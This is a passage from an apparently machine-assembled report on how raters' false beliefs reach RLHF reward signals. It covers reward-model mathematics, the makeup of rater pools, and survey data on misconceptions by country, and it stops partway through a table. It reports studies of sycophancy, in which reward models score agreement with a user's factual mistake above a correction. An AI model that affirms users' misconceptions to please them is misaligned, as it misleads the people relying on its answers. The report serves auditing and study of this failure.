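# Which popular false beliefs preference data rewards, and how the choice of raters affects it

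## How a rater's false belief becomes a rewarded answer

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. They first train a language model to continue text from a very large body of human writing, and it picks up grammar, style and many facts, along with any rumours in the text. People then judge which of the model's answers are better, and further training pushes the model toward answers like the ones they picked. Training on such judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

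In this report, a rater is anyone who judges answers, such as a paid contractor, a visitor who votes on a public leaderboard, or a user who clicks a button under an answer. A rater pool is everyone whose judgments go into one dataset. RLHF relies on the fact that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, but this stops being true when the rater is wrong about the facts.

### From a comparison to a trained chatbot

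Suppose a user asks whether cracking their knuckles will give them arthritis, and the model produces two answers. One warns that the habit wears down the joints and causes arthritis. The other explains that researchers have looked for a link and not found one. A rater reads both and picks one, which becomes the chosen answer, while the other becomes the rejected answer. The two answers and the rater's label make up a preference pair.

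The chosen answer in a pair is often just better than the other, and both may be wrong, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a binary signal before training, so the choice of a rater who hesitated over the arthritis question is treated the same as that of one who felt certain.

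The developer then fits a reward model to a large collection of pairs. This is a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, ties the scores r to the raters' choices like this:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The gap between the scores of A and B equals the log-odds of A winning, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters pick A. If raters pick A half the time, the gap is 0. A 73% win rate gives a gap of about +1, and 27% gives about −1. Everything raters care about has to fit into that one score, and the RLHF Book lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists helpfulness and honesty among the qualities it combines. An answer can therefore lose points for a falsehood and make up for it with its tone.

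Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training. Each answer's new probability equals its old probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training. Training therefore makes higher-scoring answers more common relative to lower-scoring ones, and strong training can produce a large change from a small gap in scores. Suppose the model starts out giving the arthritis myth and the correction equally often. If the myth scores 0.2 higher, training raises its share to 55% at β = 1 and to 73% at β = 5. If the myth scores 0.8 lower, training at β = 5 cuts its share to about 2%.

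The effect also depends on how often the model gives the myth to begin with. If it already gives the correction 99 times in 100, the same 0.2 gap and β = 5 raise the myth's share only from 1% to just under 3%.

Real training only roughly matches this description. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, and many teams now use another AI model's judgments instead of human ones. Lambert says the balance of human and AI data behind the latest models is unknown, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of a current chatbot's behaviour comes from human raters.

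### What counts as a misconception

Here, a misconception is a widely held factual claim that the available evidence clearly contradicts, such as the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. Whether social media causes depression in teenagers is an open question with published evidence on both sides, so a rater who leans one way has not made a mistake. Whether eating meat is wrong is a value judgment, which data alone cannot settle. A misconception pair is a preference pair in which one answer affirms a misconception and the other corrects it.

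In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) use a finer scheme for sorting claims in bulk. They label each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid (refuted), unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable (personal experiences that an outsider cannot establish). Popular misconceptions are the invalid claims that many people believe. The scheme exists because agreeing with a user is often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call an answer inappropriate agreement when it goes along with a user although the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. This category is wider than affirming a misconception, since it also includes praise for a hopeless business plan.

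False beliefs are harder to separate from disputable ones in practice than the definitions suggest. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, compiled 266 misconceptions for an experiment on rater judgment. Most are plain errors, such as that pi can be expressed as a fraction or that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. But the list also includes "inflation is always bad", which mixes a factual claim with a view about what is bad, and "overpopulation is the cause of poverty", which depends heavily on how one reads "the cause". One of the researchers checked the machine-written items with web search and GPT-4, and the researchers warn that a few statements on the list may be true. This is a problem for anyone measuring rewarded misconceptions, because some careful raters will agree with a doubtful item and be counted as holding a false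 belief.

### Raters as evidence about the truth

How much a rater's error matters depends on what the rater is meant to contribute. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

Raters treated as an extension of the developer apply the developer's standards to more cases than the developer has time for, and the developer may overrule them freely. OpenAI's researchers took this view in their 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When raters are treated as evidence, their judgments are reasons to believe something about the world or about what a community thinks. When they are treated as an authority, their judgments count because of who they are, and a representative group can settle a question that has no independent right answer, much as a legislature does.

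Coyne matches the roles to the type of question. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral is mostly a matter for extension. Judging whether a phrase is offensive requires evidence about community standards. Judging whether the chatbot has a medication dose right requires evidence about a fact that raters' votes can't change, so the raters need some sort of epistemic credentials, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge.

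On factual claims, raters' judgments are evidence about the truth but don't determine it, and someone who believes the arthritis myth is a poor source on arthritis. A rater pool that mirrors the population has a claim to legitimacy on value questions, but on factual questions it reproduces the population's errors.

Coyne treats whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election as a question of authority, though he grants that there is an objective fact about who won. The two positions are consistent if raters provide evidence about whether a claim is true but may deserve a vote on whether a chatbot should volunteer it. A single "which answer is better?" label combines both judgments.

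### What has to happen before training rewards the belief

A rater's false belief enters a chatbot's training signal only if all of the following happen.

1. The claim is at issue. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula gives nobody occasion to reward a view about arthritis.
2. The two answers differ on it. Developers usually want both answers to come from the model in training or a close relative, and a model that reliably corrects a myth will correct it twice. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, can move the reward for agreement relative to correction. Mixed pairs may be a minority. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far answers went along with the user, the two were level in 39.6% of pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of paid raters' judgments. The figure was 51.8% for the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and 69.8%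 for Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.
3. The rater notices. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on the choice, and a false claim in the fourth paragraph may escape attention altogether. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that raters read the word "helpful" differently. Someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" may see the false claim and still not weigh it.
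4. The rater judges from belief. A rater who looks the claim up will usually find the correction, whatever they thought before.
5. Nothing later removes the label. Some developers screen raters against their own answers: the InstructGPT team set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with the researchers. Anthropic's 2022 team did not filter raters by agreement, apart from banning a few who did very poor work. Combining several raters' labels can also outvote a lone believer. None of this helps when the people who do the screening share the misconception.

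### A working formula

The formula below is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the literature. It takes a misconception pair as given, assumes that the rater notices the disputed claim and that the label survives, and covers only how the rater decides:

P(false answer preferred) = (1 − c)(b + u/2) + c·e

The belief share b is the fraction of the rater pool that holds the misconception, and the undecided share u is the fraction with no opinion on the claim. The look-up rate c is the fraction of judgments in which the rater checks the claim against a source, and e is how often a rater who checks still picks the false answer. Among raters who do not check, believers pick the false answer, those who know the claim is false pick the correction, and the undecided choose between the two at random with equal probability.

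Take a misconception that a quarter of the pool holds and on which another quarter has no opinion, so b = 0.25 and u = 0.25. Let raters check one claim in five (c = 0.2) and go wrong in 5% of those checks (e = 0.05). Then

0.8 × (0.25 + 0.125) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31

The label will favour the falsehood in about 31% of such pairs. A reward model fits the overall tendency, and the log-odds of the false answer being preferred are ln(0.31 / 0.69) = −0.80. The model therefore scores the false answer lower, and training pushes the chatbot toward the correction.

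This holds when the answers are otherwise equal, but they seldom are. If the false answer is longer or friendlier in a way that adds 1 to its log-odds of being chosen, the total comes to about +0.20 and raters pick it 55% of the time. An advantage of +1 is large, enough to win 73% of comparisons when nothing else separates the answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that when only one of two answers used list-style formatting, human raters chose the formatted one 65.5% of the time, or about +0.64 in log-odds. That would bring the false answer to −0.16, close to even but still losing. It would need two or three modest advantages together to be chosen more than half the time.

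Without the advantages, the formula makes a prediction that survey data can test. If nobody checks, raters prefer the false answer on balance only when b + u/2 exceeds one half. With c = 0.2 and e = 0.05, b + u/2 must exceed about 0.61. At the same e, once raters check more than about 53% of claims, they don't prefer the false answer on balance, however popular the belief. The table gives the probability that a rater prefers the false answer when u = 0.25 and e = 0.05.

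| Belief share b | No checking (c = 0) | One in five (c = 0.2) | Half (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

By this reasoning, many familiar myths should lose to accurate answers. The more worrying myths are those that about half the raters believe and those that appear in the better-written answer.

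Several of the formula's assumptions are uncertain. The even split of undecided raters is a guess. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people give answers on subjects where they have no opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same happens in preference data. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions, which is a reason to doubt an even split. Those ratings concerned values and harm, so the lean on factual claims could be different. If 70% of undecided raters choose the false answer, perhaps because it sounds familiar, the result in the worked example rises from 0.31 to 0.35. It also rises to 0.35 if believers never check and everyone else checks slightly more, so that the overall rate of checking stays the same.

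A bigger problem is that b may not be the share of the pool that holds the belief. On a public leaderboard, the person who writes the prompt also picks the answer, and a user who states a misconception in the prompt presumably believes it. With b = 0.9, u = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives 0.77. Shapira and colleagues conjecture on similar grounds that data labelled by the prompts' own authors will produce more sycophantic models, meaning models that agree with users at the expense of the truth. They have not tested this.

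They also note that a rater who knows the user is wrong may still prefer the answer that feels kinder, which the formula leaves out. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, all else equal. Each feature had a modest effect, at most about 6 percentage points, and the same data also rewarded truthfulness.

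In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the average of the log-odds over mixed pairs determines the reward, and it can favor a different answer than the average win rate does. Suppose the false answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the falsehood is blatant. Its average win rate is 54%, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the correction gets the higher reward.

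Experiments on trained reward models suggest that they fairly often score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user gave a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they sampled several replies and kept the top scorer, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Many of the wrong answers were trivia mistakes that few people would share, so popular belief cannot explain the whole figure.

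The experiment with the 266 misconceptions is the closest thing to a direct test of raters. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two answers to a user who had stated a misconception. One argued persuasively for it, and the other corrected it and explained why. Five people judged each pair without internet access, so the look-up rate was close to zero. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably on the harder items. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false answer higher on 45% of the hardest items. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time across the whole set. Each false answer was the one that another reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so 95% is nearer a worst case than a typical rate. The result does show that a correction scores much worse without an explanation.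 The crowdworkers' choices fit the prediction that most misconceptions lose, but they don't show where the one-half threshold lies, because Sharma and colleagues graded difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each claim to be true, not by how many raters believed it.

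## Finding out who the raters are

The formula above requires the share of raters who hold the false belief, which developers rarely publish. The surveys behind the best-documented preference datasets asked raters about their age, schooling and background, but not whether they believed any particular myth. The practical alternative is to find out who the raters are and then look up what similar people believe. Finding out who they are is hard because recent documentation gives much less detail than the best older documentation.

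### The documented pools

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge answers for InstructGPT. They came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI then sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. The published nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three-quarters were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree.

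*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reads too much into these numbers when it puts Filipinos and Bangladeshis at 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers. Eight people in the survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi, but about 22 of the contractors gave no nationality, so the true number on the team could be anywhere from eight to 30, or 20% to 75%. The survey also covered only one team in 2022, which is weak evidence about who rates answers for OpenAI now.

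Anthropic described its raters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the HH-RLHF dataset. Most worked through Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest through Upwork. The MTurk workers all lived in the US and held Amazon's "Master" qualification. The team had tried the general and international MTurk population and found the data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

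The team read the most prolific workers' conversations with the model and kept a "select" group whose writing was sophisticated and varied, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. It did not screen workers by agreement. When the researchers later compared their own labels with the crowdworkers', the two matched only about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. Nobody has reported how many of the disagreements were about facts.

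| Group | People surveyed | Country | Under 35 | 65 or over | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | 19 of about 40 | At least ten countries | 74% | None | 89% |
| HH-RLHF, general workers | 115 | US | 25% | 2% | 64% |
| HH-RLHF, select workers | 28 | US | 46% | None | 71% |

The HH-RLHF workers lived in the US but were not representative of its population. Only one of the 115 general workers identified as Hispanic, compared with roughly 19% of the US population.

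Later datasets recruited more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The UK and US samples, of 300 people each, matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. The other participants came from 33 country studies, with quotas to stop any one region from dominating. Participants wrote their own prompts, mostly about values or controversies, and scored answers from 21 models on a slider. The researchers say the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

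Outside the UK and the US, PRISM has about 900 people in 33 studies, or roughly 27 per study. Even with a random sample of 27, an estimate that 50% of people hold a belief would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so PRISM can't replace a national survey of Chile or Mexico. Community Alignment's five countries should be easier to compare, provided each has enough raters.

### A few people can supply most of the labels

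Estimates of how common a belief is among raters should include the share of judgments made by people who hold it, as well as the share of people, because a few raters can produce most of the data. In the early HH-RLHF work, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a related Anthropic project in which 324 US crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers, and about 50 of them made about 80% of the attempts.

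Suppose 20 busy raters supply 80% of the labels and 100 occasional raters supply the rest, with the labels split evenly within each group. If two of the busy raters and 40 of the occasional ones believe a myth, believers are 35% of the raters but supply only 16% of the labels. If instead eight of the busy raters and ten of the occasional ones believe it, believers are 15% of the raters but supply 34% of the labels, and the data would favor the myth much more than a headcount would predict.

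Chance also matters more when there are few raters. Suppose 25% of the public believes a myth, and 20 raters drawn at random do equal shares of the work. On average, five of them will believe it, but there is about a 1.4% chance that ten or more will. Across a hundred such myths, one or two would probably be believed by at least half of the raters, and a national survey would not reveal which ones.

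InstructGPT's labeling method further increased each person's influence. A contractor ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers trained the reward model on every pair in the ranking. If four of nine answers affirm a myth and five correct it, one ranking yields 20 misconception pairs, all reflecting one person's belief. An auditor who counted those as 20 independent votes would greatly overstate the evidence.

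### Why a pool differs from any national public

Where a vendor recruits strongly affects who the raters are. In the teaching slides *Collecting Training Data*, Eckman (2024) says labelers tend to come from the Global South, which fits the InstructGPT survey but not HH-RLHF. Two pools hired in the same year can therefore hold quite different beliefs.

Paid online work also attracts some groups more than others. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) reports that US crowdworkers were slightly younger and more educated than the general population, but had lower incomes. *Mintaka* (2022), a question-answering dataset, surveyed 400 of the MTurk workers who wrote its questions and found that 72% were between 25 and 44. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot, reports that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers, as expected from its sourcing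 methods. Such pools will contain few believers in a myth that is mainly popular with retired people, and more believers in one that spreads among people in their twenties and thirties.

Raters' political balance also varies. In an experiment described in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), 46% of the 200 US MTurk workers were Democrats and 28% were Republicans. This matters for facts that people dispute along party lines.

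Requiring English excludes a larger share of people in countries where it is not the main language. PRISM's participants in Mexico had to speak English and do paid studies online, which makes them unusual among Mexicans. National survey data will therefore describe a pool's American raters better than its Mexican ones. In late 2023, 84% of PRISM's raters had already used a language model, either directly or through another product.

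Then come the screening tests. OpenAI looked at four things when it chose the InstructGPT contractors:

- whether they flagged the same text as sensitive that the researchers did
- whether they ranked answers as the researchers did
- how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts, with a soft cut-off of six out of seven
- which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise, a question OpenAI asked because it could not legally hire by demographic criteria

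On matters of tone and offence, this favoured people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. None of the four criteria directly measured knowledge of the world, so a candidate could believe many myths and still pass. Preferring a myth to its correction would lose a candidate marks only if the ranking test happened to include such a pair, and most of the customer prompts behind the test were unlikely to produce one. About 12% of those prompts were open-ended factual questions, while 46% were requests to generate text such as ads and stories.

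Buyers filter again once the work has started. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with data delivered weekly and the first weeks spent on calibration. Buyers expect to discard more data for quality from the early batches than from later ones. The buyer decides what counts as quality, so this stage can also pull the remaining labels toward the developer's own views.

Finally, the demographic figures are unreliable. MTurk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reported frequently lying on demographic questions. They also considered the Master qualification, which Anthropic required, a biased and largely ineffective quality filter. Some researchers never ask about demographics. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) gives platform-wide figures from 2018 (75% of MTurk workers in the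 US, 16% in India) instead of describing its own raters, so readers can't know who did the work.

### What is known about 2025 and 2026

Nobody outside the companies can make a table like the one above for a leading chatbot of 2026. Lambert says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public releases he names are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, so they are natural candidates for an audit.

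Business relationships are an unreliable guide to who the raters are. Lambert reports that some data companies have listed customers they never worked with, so a company's logo on a vendor's website doesn't prove that the vendor's raters trained that company's models. Default contract terms also often forbid the buyer from releasing the data.

Public sources suggest a move from generalists toward specialists, but they don't show how far it has gone. InstructGPT's contractors judged nearly everything, from ad copy to summaries to factual questions. Lambert now describes "professional workforces" behind the most popular models. Buyers must book labelling for mathematical reasoning and code weeks ahead, because vendors don't have enough people to meet demand. People also write prompts and work on hard tasks at the edge of what models can do. Lambert gives no count of specialists, and crowdworkers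 are still in use. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), teaching material on training data, lists workers from Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific as labellers and describes their quality and training as variable.

The shift to specialist raters may matter less for popular misconceptions than it seems. A mathematician hired to compare proofs will seldom see a question about detox diets. If specialists mostly take over mathematics and code, generalists, ordinary users and AI judges are left to rate the everyday questions where myths come up. This is an inference, since no vendor has published which raters handle which topics.

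Academic work still uses older pools of raters. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised chatbots, uses the PRISM data and notes that few datasets have the features such research needs. Some current findings about raters from many countries are therefore based on data from people who took part in November and December 2023.

### Whether the pool's country shows up in the model

Raters' backgrounds affect their labels even on tasks with right answers. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter*, Pei and Jurgens had 459 Americans read passages and highlight the answers to questions. Scores ran from 0 to 1, based on overlap with the reference answer. People with graduate degrees scored about 0.06 higher than people with only a high-school education, and those aged 50 to 54 scored about 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25. Participants had the passage in front of them, so the test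 measured reading rather than prior belief. Raters who judge from memory might differ more.

A small project at Stanford tested whether such differences survive training. The researchers used ratings from PRISM participants in the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico to build about 600 preference pairs for each country. They included only conversations in which participants could talk about anything, not those PRISM had steered toward values or controversy. They trained a separate copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each country's pairs. They then gave all four copies questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey, and compared each copy's answers with those of the public in each country.

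The copies did not reliably match opinion in their own raters' countries. All four were closer to American and British opinion (a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). The American and British copies each matched their own country about 0.02 better than the other three, while the Mexican copy matched its own 0.016 worse and the Chilean copy 0.033 worse. Every margin of error included zero. This is what one would expect if the copies had kept the leanings of the model they all started from. The researchers found only small reliable differences in writing style, such as more colons from the American copy and more question marks from the British one.

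This is weak evidence that raters' countries don't matter. The model is tiny, and 600 pairs is very little data. A gap of two points on PRISM's 100-point slider was enough to count as a preference, so many pairs were probably close to noise. The Chilean and Mexican comparisons also used fewer survey questions, roughly 200 to 500 compared with about 1,000 for the US and the UK.

A more basic problem is that the training conversations were deliberately neutral, so they probably contained few misconception pairs. The project tested whether a model picks up its raters' national opinions from training on unrelated chat, and found no sign that it does. How much a model picks up a belief that raters do act on is a separate question.

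OpenAI's check on new raters has a similar limit. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so two pools with quite different beliefs could easily have agreed on which model was better.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with survey answers from three countries and found that no model came closest to the population of the country it was made in. This is a good reason not to guess a model's opinions from its developer's home country, but it does not show how raters affect those opinions, because a developer can hire raters anywhere. *CARE* (2025) found that tuning models on human preferences about cultural questions improved their average scores on such questions, while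 one model's results on general benchmarks barely changed. It did not compare raters from different countries, though, and general benchmarks do not reliably detect belief in popular myths.

None of these experiments tests whether a national pool's factual errors reach the model. A direct test would use a myth that is common in one country and rare in another, have raters in both countries judge the same misconception pairs, and train a copy of the same model on each country's preferences. The formula predicts a large difference between the two sets of preferences. With 10% of raters undecided, one claim in five checked and a 5% error rate after checking, the false answer gets 21% of the preferences when 20% of raters believe the myth and 53% when 60% do. If the two models turned out the same, the formula would be missing something important.

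### What to ask a vendor

1. How many people judged the data, and what share of the labels came from the busiest 20?
2. Which countries do they live in, which languages do they read well, and how did you verify this?
3. What are their ages and education levels, and how many of them answered that survey?
4. What test did they have to pass, who decided the right answers, and did any of it cover factual claims?
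5. Who judged the health, economics and politics prompts? Were they specialists in those subjects?
6. Did the raters write the prompts they judged?
7. Does each label carry an anonymous rater ID, as PRISM's ratings do?
8. Can we put a dozen factual questions to the raters ourselves?

The last question is worth pressing, because the answers would give belief shares for the actual pool and make much of the guesswork unnecessary.

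If the vendor won't say, you can assume that most raters are between 25 and 44, that most have a degree, that hardly any are over 65, that nobody tested their general knowledge, and that a few dozen people wrote most of the labels. It is safer not to assume a country, and instead to run the formula on survey figures for the US and at least one other plausible country, such as the Philippines, and keep the whole range of results. Where a survey reports younger and more educated respondents separately, their figures are the better ones to use.

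## How false beliefs differ from country to country

A developer who knows that a pool's raters live mostly in India and the US, for example, can use surveys of the public in those countries to estimate what share of the raters hold a given false belief. Question wording varies between national polls, which makes countries hard to compare, but a few international surveys use the same questions in many countries. The most useful recent ones come from the Edelman Trust Institute, a think tank owned by the communications firm Edelman, and from Ipsos, a market-research company.

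### Six health claims in 13 countries

The Edelman Trust Institute's *2026 Edelman Trust Barometer Special Report* (2026) surveyed 16,009 people online in 16 countries, about 1,000 in each, in late February and early March 2026. Respondents marked six health claims as true, false or "don't know / not sure". For the formula in the first section, the "true" answers give the belief share b and the "don't know" answers give the undecided share u.

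The institute did not ask people in China, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates about the six claims, so the results cover 13 countries and about 13,000 people. Scientific American's *‘Staggering’ number of people believe unproven claims about vaccines, raw milk* and other press coverage attribute the results to all 16 countries.

| Claim | True, 13-country average | Don't know, average | Lowest "true" share | Highest "true" share |
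|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal protein is healthier than plant-based protein | 32% | 30% | Japan, 13% | India, 49% |
| Fluoride in drinking water has no health benefits and can be dangerous | 32% | 33% | Canada and UK, 24% | India, 54% |
| The risks of childhood vaccinations greatly outweigh the benefits | 31% | 18% | Japan, 19% | India, 54% |
| Raw milk is healthier than pasteurised milk | 28% | 28% | Japan, 14% | South Africa, 60% |
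| Taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy can lead to autism in the child | 25% | 39% | Canada, Japan and UK, 17% | India, 46% |
| Vaccines are a means of population control | 25% | 17% | Japan and South Korea, 13% | South Africa, 42% |

Edelman calls these claims "divisive", and not all of them are misconceptions in the sense defined earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The health misinformation crisis is bigger than anyone thought*, calls all six "widely debunked". That is too strong for the claim about animal protein, whose truth depends on the food and on what "healthier" means. The fluoride claim combines two statements, and someone may mark it true because of the second. In parts of India, groundwater naturally contains enough fluoride to damage teeth and bones, so an Indian respondent who calls fluoride dangerous may be reporting a real local hazard. The claims about raw milk and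 about vaccines as population control are much safer choices for an audit.

On average, 70% of people believed at least one of the six claims. The share was 89% in India and 88% in South Africa, and lowest in Japan, Canada and the US, at 50% to 61%. This share can't be used in the formula, because each misconception pair concerns one claim, and on average no claim was believed by more than 32% of people.

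Americans who believe one of these false claims tend to believe others too. If the beliefs were unrelated, the separate US shares would imply that 81% of Americans believe at least one, but Fierce Pharma's *Patients less confident than ever about health choices* reports 61%. A single rater who labels many comparisons can therefore tilt the data toward several myths at once.

People with a university education were about as likely as everyone else to believe three or more of the claims (29% and 28%). Graduates were somewhat less often undecided and more often right, though. For example, 62% of them rejected the population-control claim, compared with 54% of people without a degree. Age mattered much more, with 40% of people aged 18 to 34 believing three or more claims, compared with 17% of those aged 55 or over.

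Among people who believed three or more of the claims, 46% had let AI platforms influence their health decisions, compared with 13% of those who believed none. This suggests that believers are more common among ordinary users who ask chatbots about health than among the general public.

### What an online panel cannot show

The findings have not been peer reviewed, as Scientific American notes. Edelman advises companies on communication, and its report includes a "playbook for influence", so the firm has some commercial interest in presenting these beliefs as widespread. The figures may still be right, but a second survey with the same questions would help to check them.

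Edelman's survey was conducted online, and Edelman puts internet use at 70% of the population in India, 73% in Indonesia and 78% in South Africa. It says that online samples in such countries tend to be younger, more urban and more affluent. Its Indian respondents also took the survey in English. These are serious flaws in an estimate of what Indians believe, but they are closer to an advantage when estimating what Indian raters believe, because those raters are online and mostly read English too.

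The survey also gives no way to tell firm believers from people who clicked "true" without much thought. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which could inflate the Indian figures, the highest on four of the six claims. This tendency probably can't explain all of the gap, because it should also raise agreement with true statements. When Ipsos presented people in 32 countries with the true statement that the past ten years were the warmest on record, agreement was lowest in India, at 44%.

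People's survey answers may also not predict their choices. Reich, a sociologist quoted in CIDRAP's *New global health misinformation survey reveals deep divides*, points out that people who distrust drug companies usually still accept life-saving medicines. A rater who marks a claim in favour of raw milk as true may still prefer a chatbot answer that gives clear reasons for pasteurisation. Nobody has surveyed a group of raters and then had the same people judge misconception pairs on the same claims.

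### Crime, immigration, wealth and climate

Ipsos covers subjects and some countries that Edelman leaves out. Its *Perils of Perception* (2024) surveyed 22,989 people in 30 countries. In 25 of them, most respondents said their country's homicide rate was higher than in 2000. According to Ipsos, the rate was about the same or lower in every country except Mexico. The share answering "higher" was 85% in Chile, 74% in South Africa, 59% in Colombia, 56% in the US and 39% in India.

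These figures can be used in the formula, but Ipsos published no "don't know" share for the question, so u has to be set to zero. Each person also answered about their own country. A Colombian rater who wrongly thinks murder has risen in Colombia may have no opinion about murder in Canada, so the 59% applies only to prompts about Colombia.

Other questions in the same survey asked for a number, and their results can't go into the formula directly. On average, people guessed that immigrants make up 24% of their country's population, when the true average is 11%, and guesses were too high in 29 of the 30 countries. In Colombia the average guess was 23% against a true 4%, and in the US 30% against 15%. But an average of 23% could come from nearly everyone guessing about 23% or from a minority guessing 80%, so it doesn't give the share of Colombians who would prefer a particular false answer.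 To find that share, an auditor would need the individual guesses or would have to ask raters about a specific statement.

Americans and Indians erred in opposite directions on wealth. Americans guessed on average that the richest 1% of households own 60% of their country's wealth, when the actual share was 35%. Indians guessed 16%, when the actual share was 33%. American raters might therefore reward an answer that exaggerates the concentration of wealth, and Indian raters one that understates it, so a combined figure for how many people get this wrong would not show which error to expect.

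In this survey, an average of 25% believed that elites in their country have a project to replace the population with immigrants. However, Ipsos' chart of the country results lists the countries in exactly the same order as its chart for a separate question about election security. The country labels are probably a copying mistake, so only the average is safe to use.

Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2025) covers 32 countries and is the only one of these surveys to include the Philippines. In France, 58% of respondents agreed that electric cars are as bad for the planet as petrol cars, compared with 50% in Germany, 38% in both the US and India, 31% in the Philippines and 23% in Colombia. Agreement that climate scientists have reached no consensus about the effects of climate change varied less, from 21% in Great Britain and Sweden to 40% in Hungary.

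For these statements Ipsos published only the share who agreed, not the share who were undecided, so it makes sense to calculate both extremes. In the US, 38% agreed with the claim about electric cars. If everyone else rejected the claim, b + u/2 would be 0.38, and if everyone else were undecided, it would be 0.69. With one claim in five checked and a 5% error rate after checking, raters would prefer the false answer between 31% and 56% of the time. That range includes 50%, so we can't tell whether the data would favour the myth.

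In a study of 38 countries, about one person in five believed that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children, and another 38% were unsure (Duffy, 2018, *More than half of people in Britain, France, Italy still wrongly link*). Belief ranged from 44% in India to 8% in Spain. In Britain, 55% either believed it or were unsure. India also ranked highest in Edelman's 2026 survey, but the vaccine claims in that survey are worded differently, so comparing the two can't show whether belief has risen or fallen since.

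### Which misconceptions are worldwide and which are local

One rough way to sort misconceptions is to divide the highest national share of believers by the lowest. The table gives this ratio for six claims, with figures for countries where developers or platforms are known to recruit raters or study participants. A dash means the survey did not cover that country.

| Claim and survey | US | India | Philippines | Colombia | South Africa | Lowest–highest | Ratio |
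|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scientific consensus on the effects of climate change (Ipsos 2025) | 24% | 36% | 27% | 34% | 27% | 21–40% | 1.9 |
| Homicide rate is higher than in 2000 (Ipsos 2024) | 56% | 39% | – | 59% | 74% | 39–85% | 2.2 |
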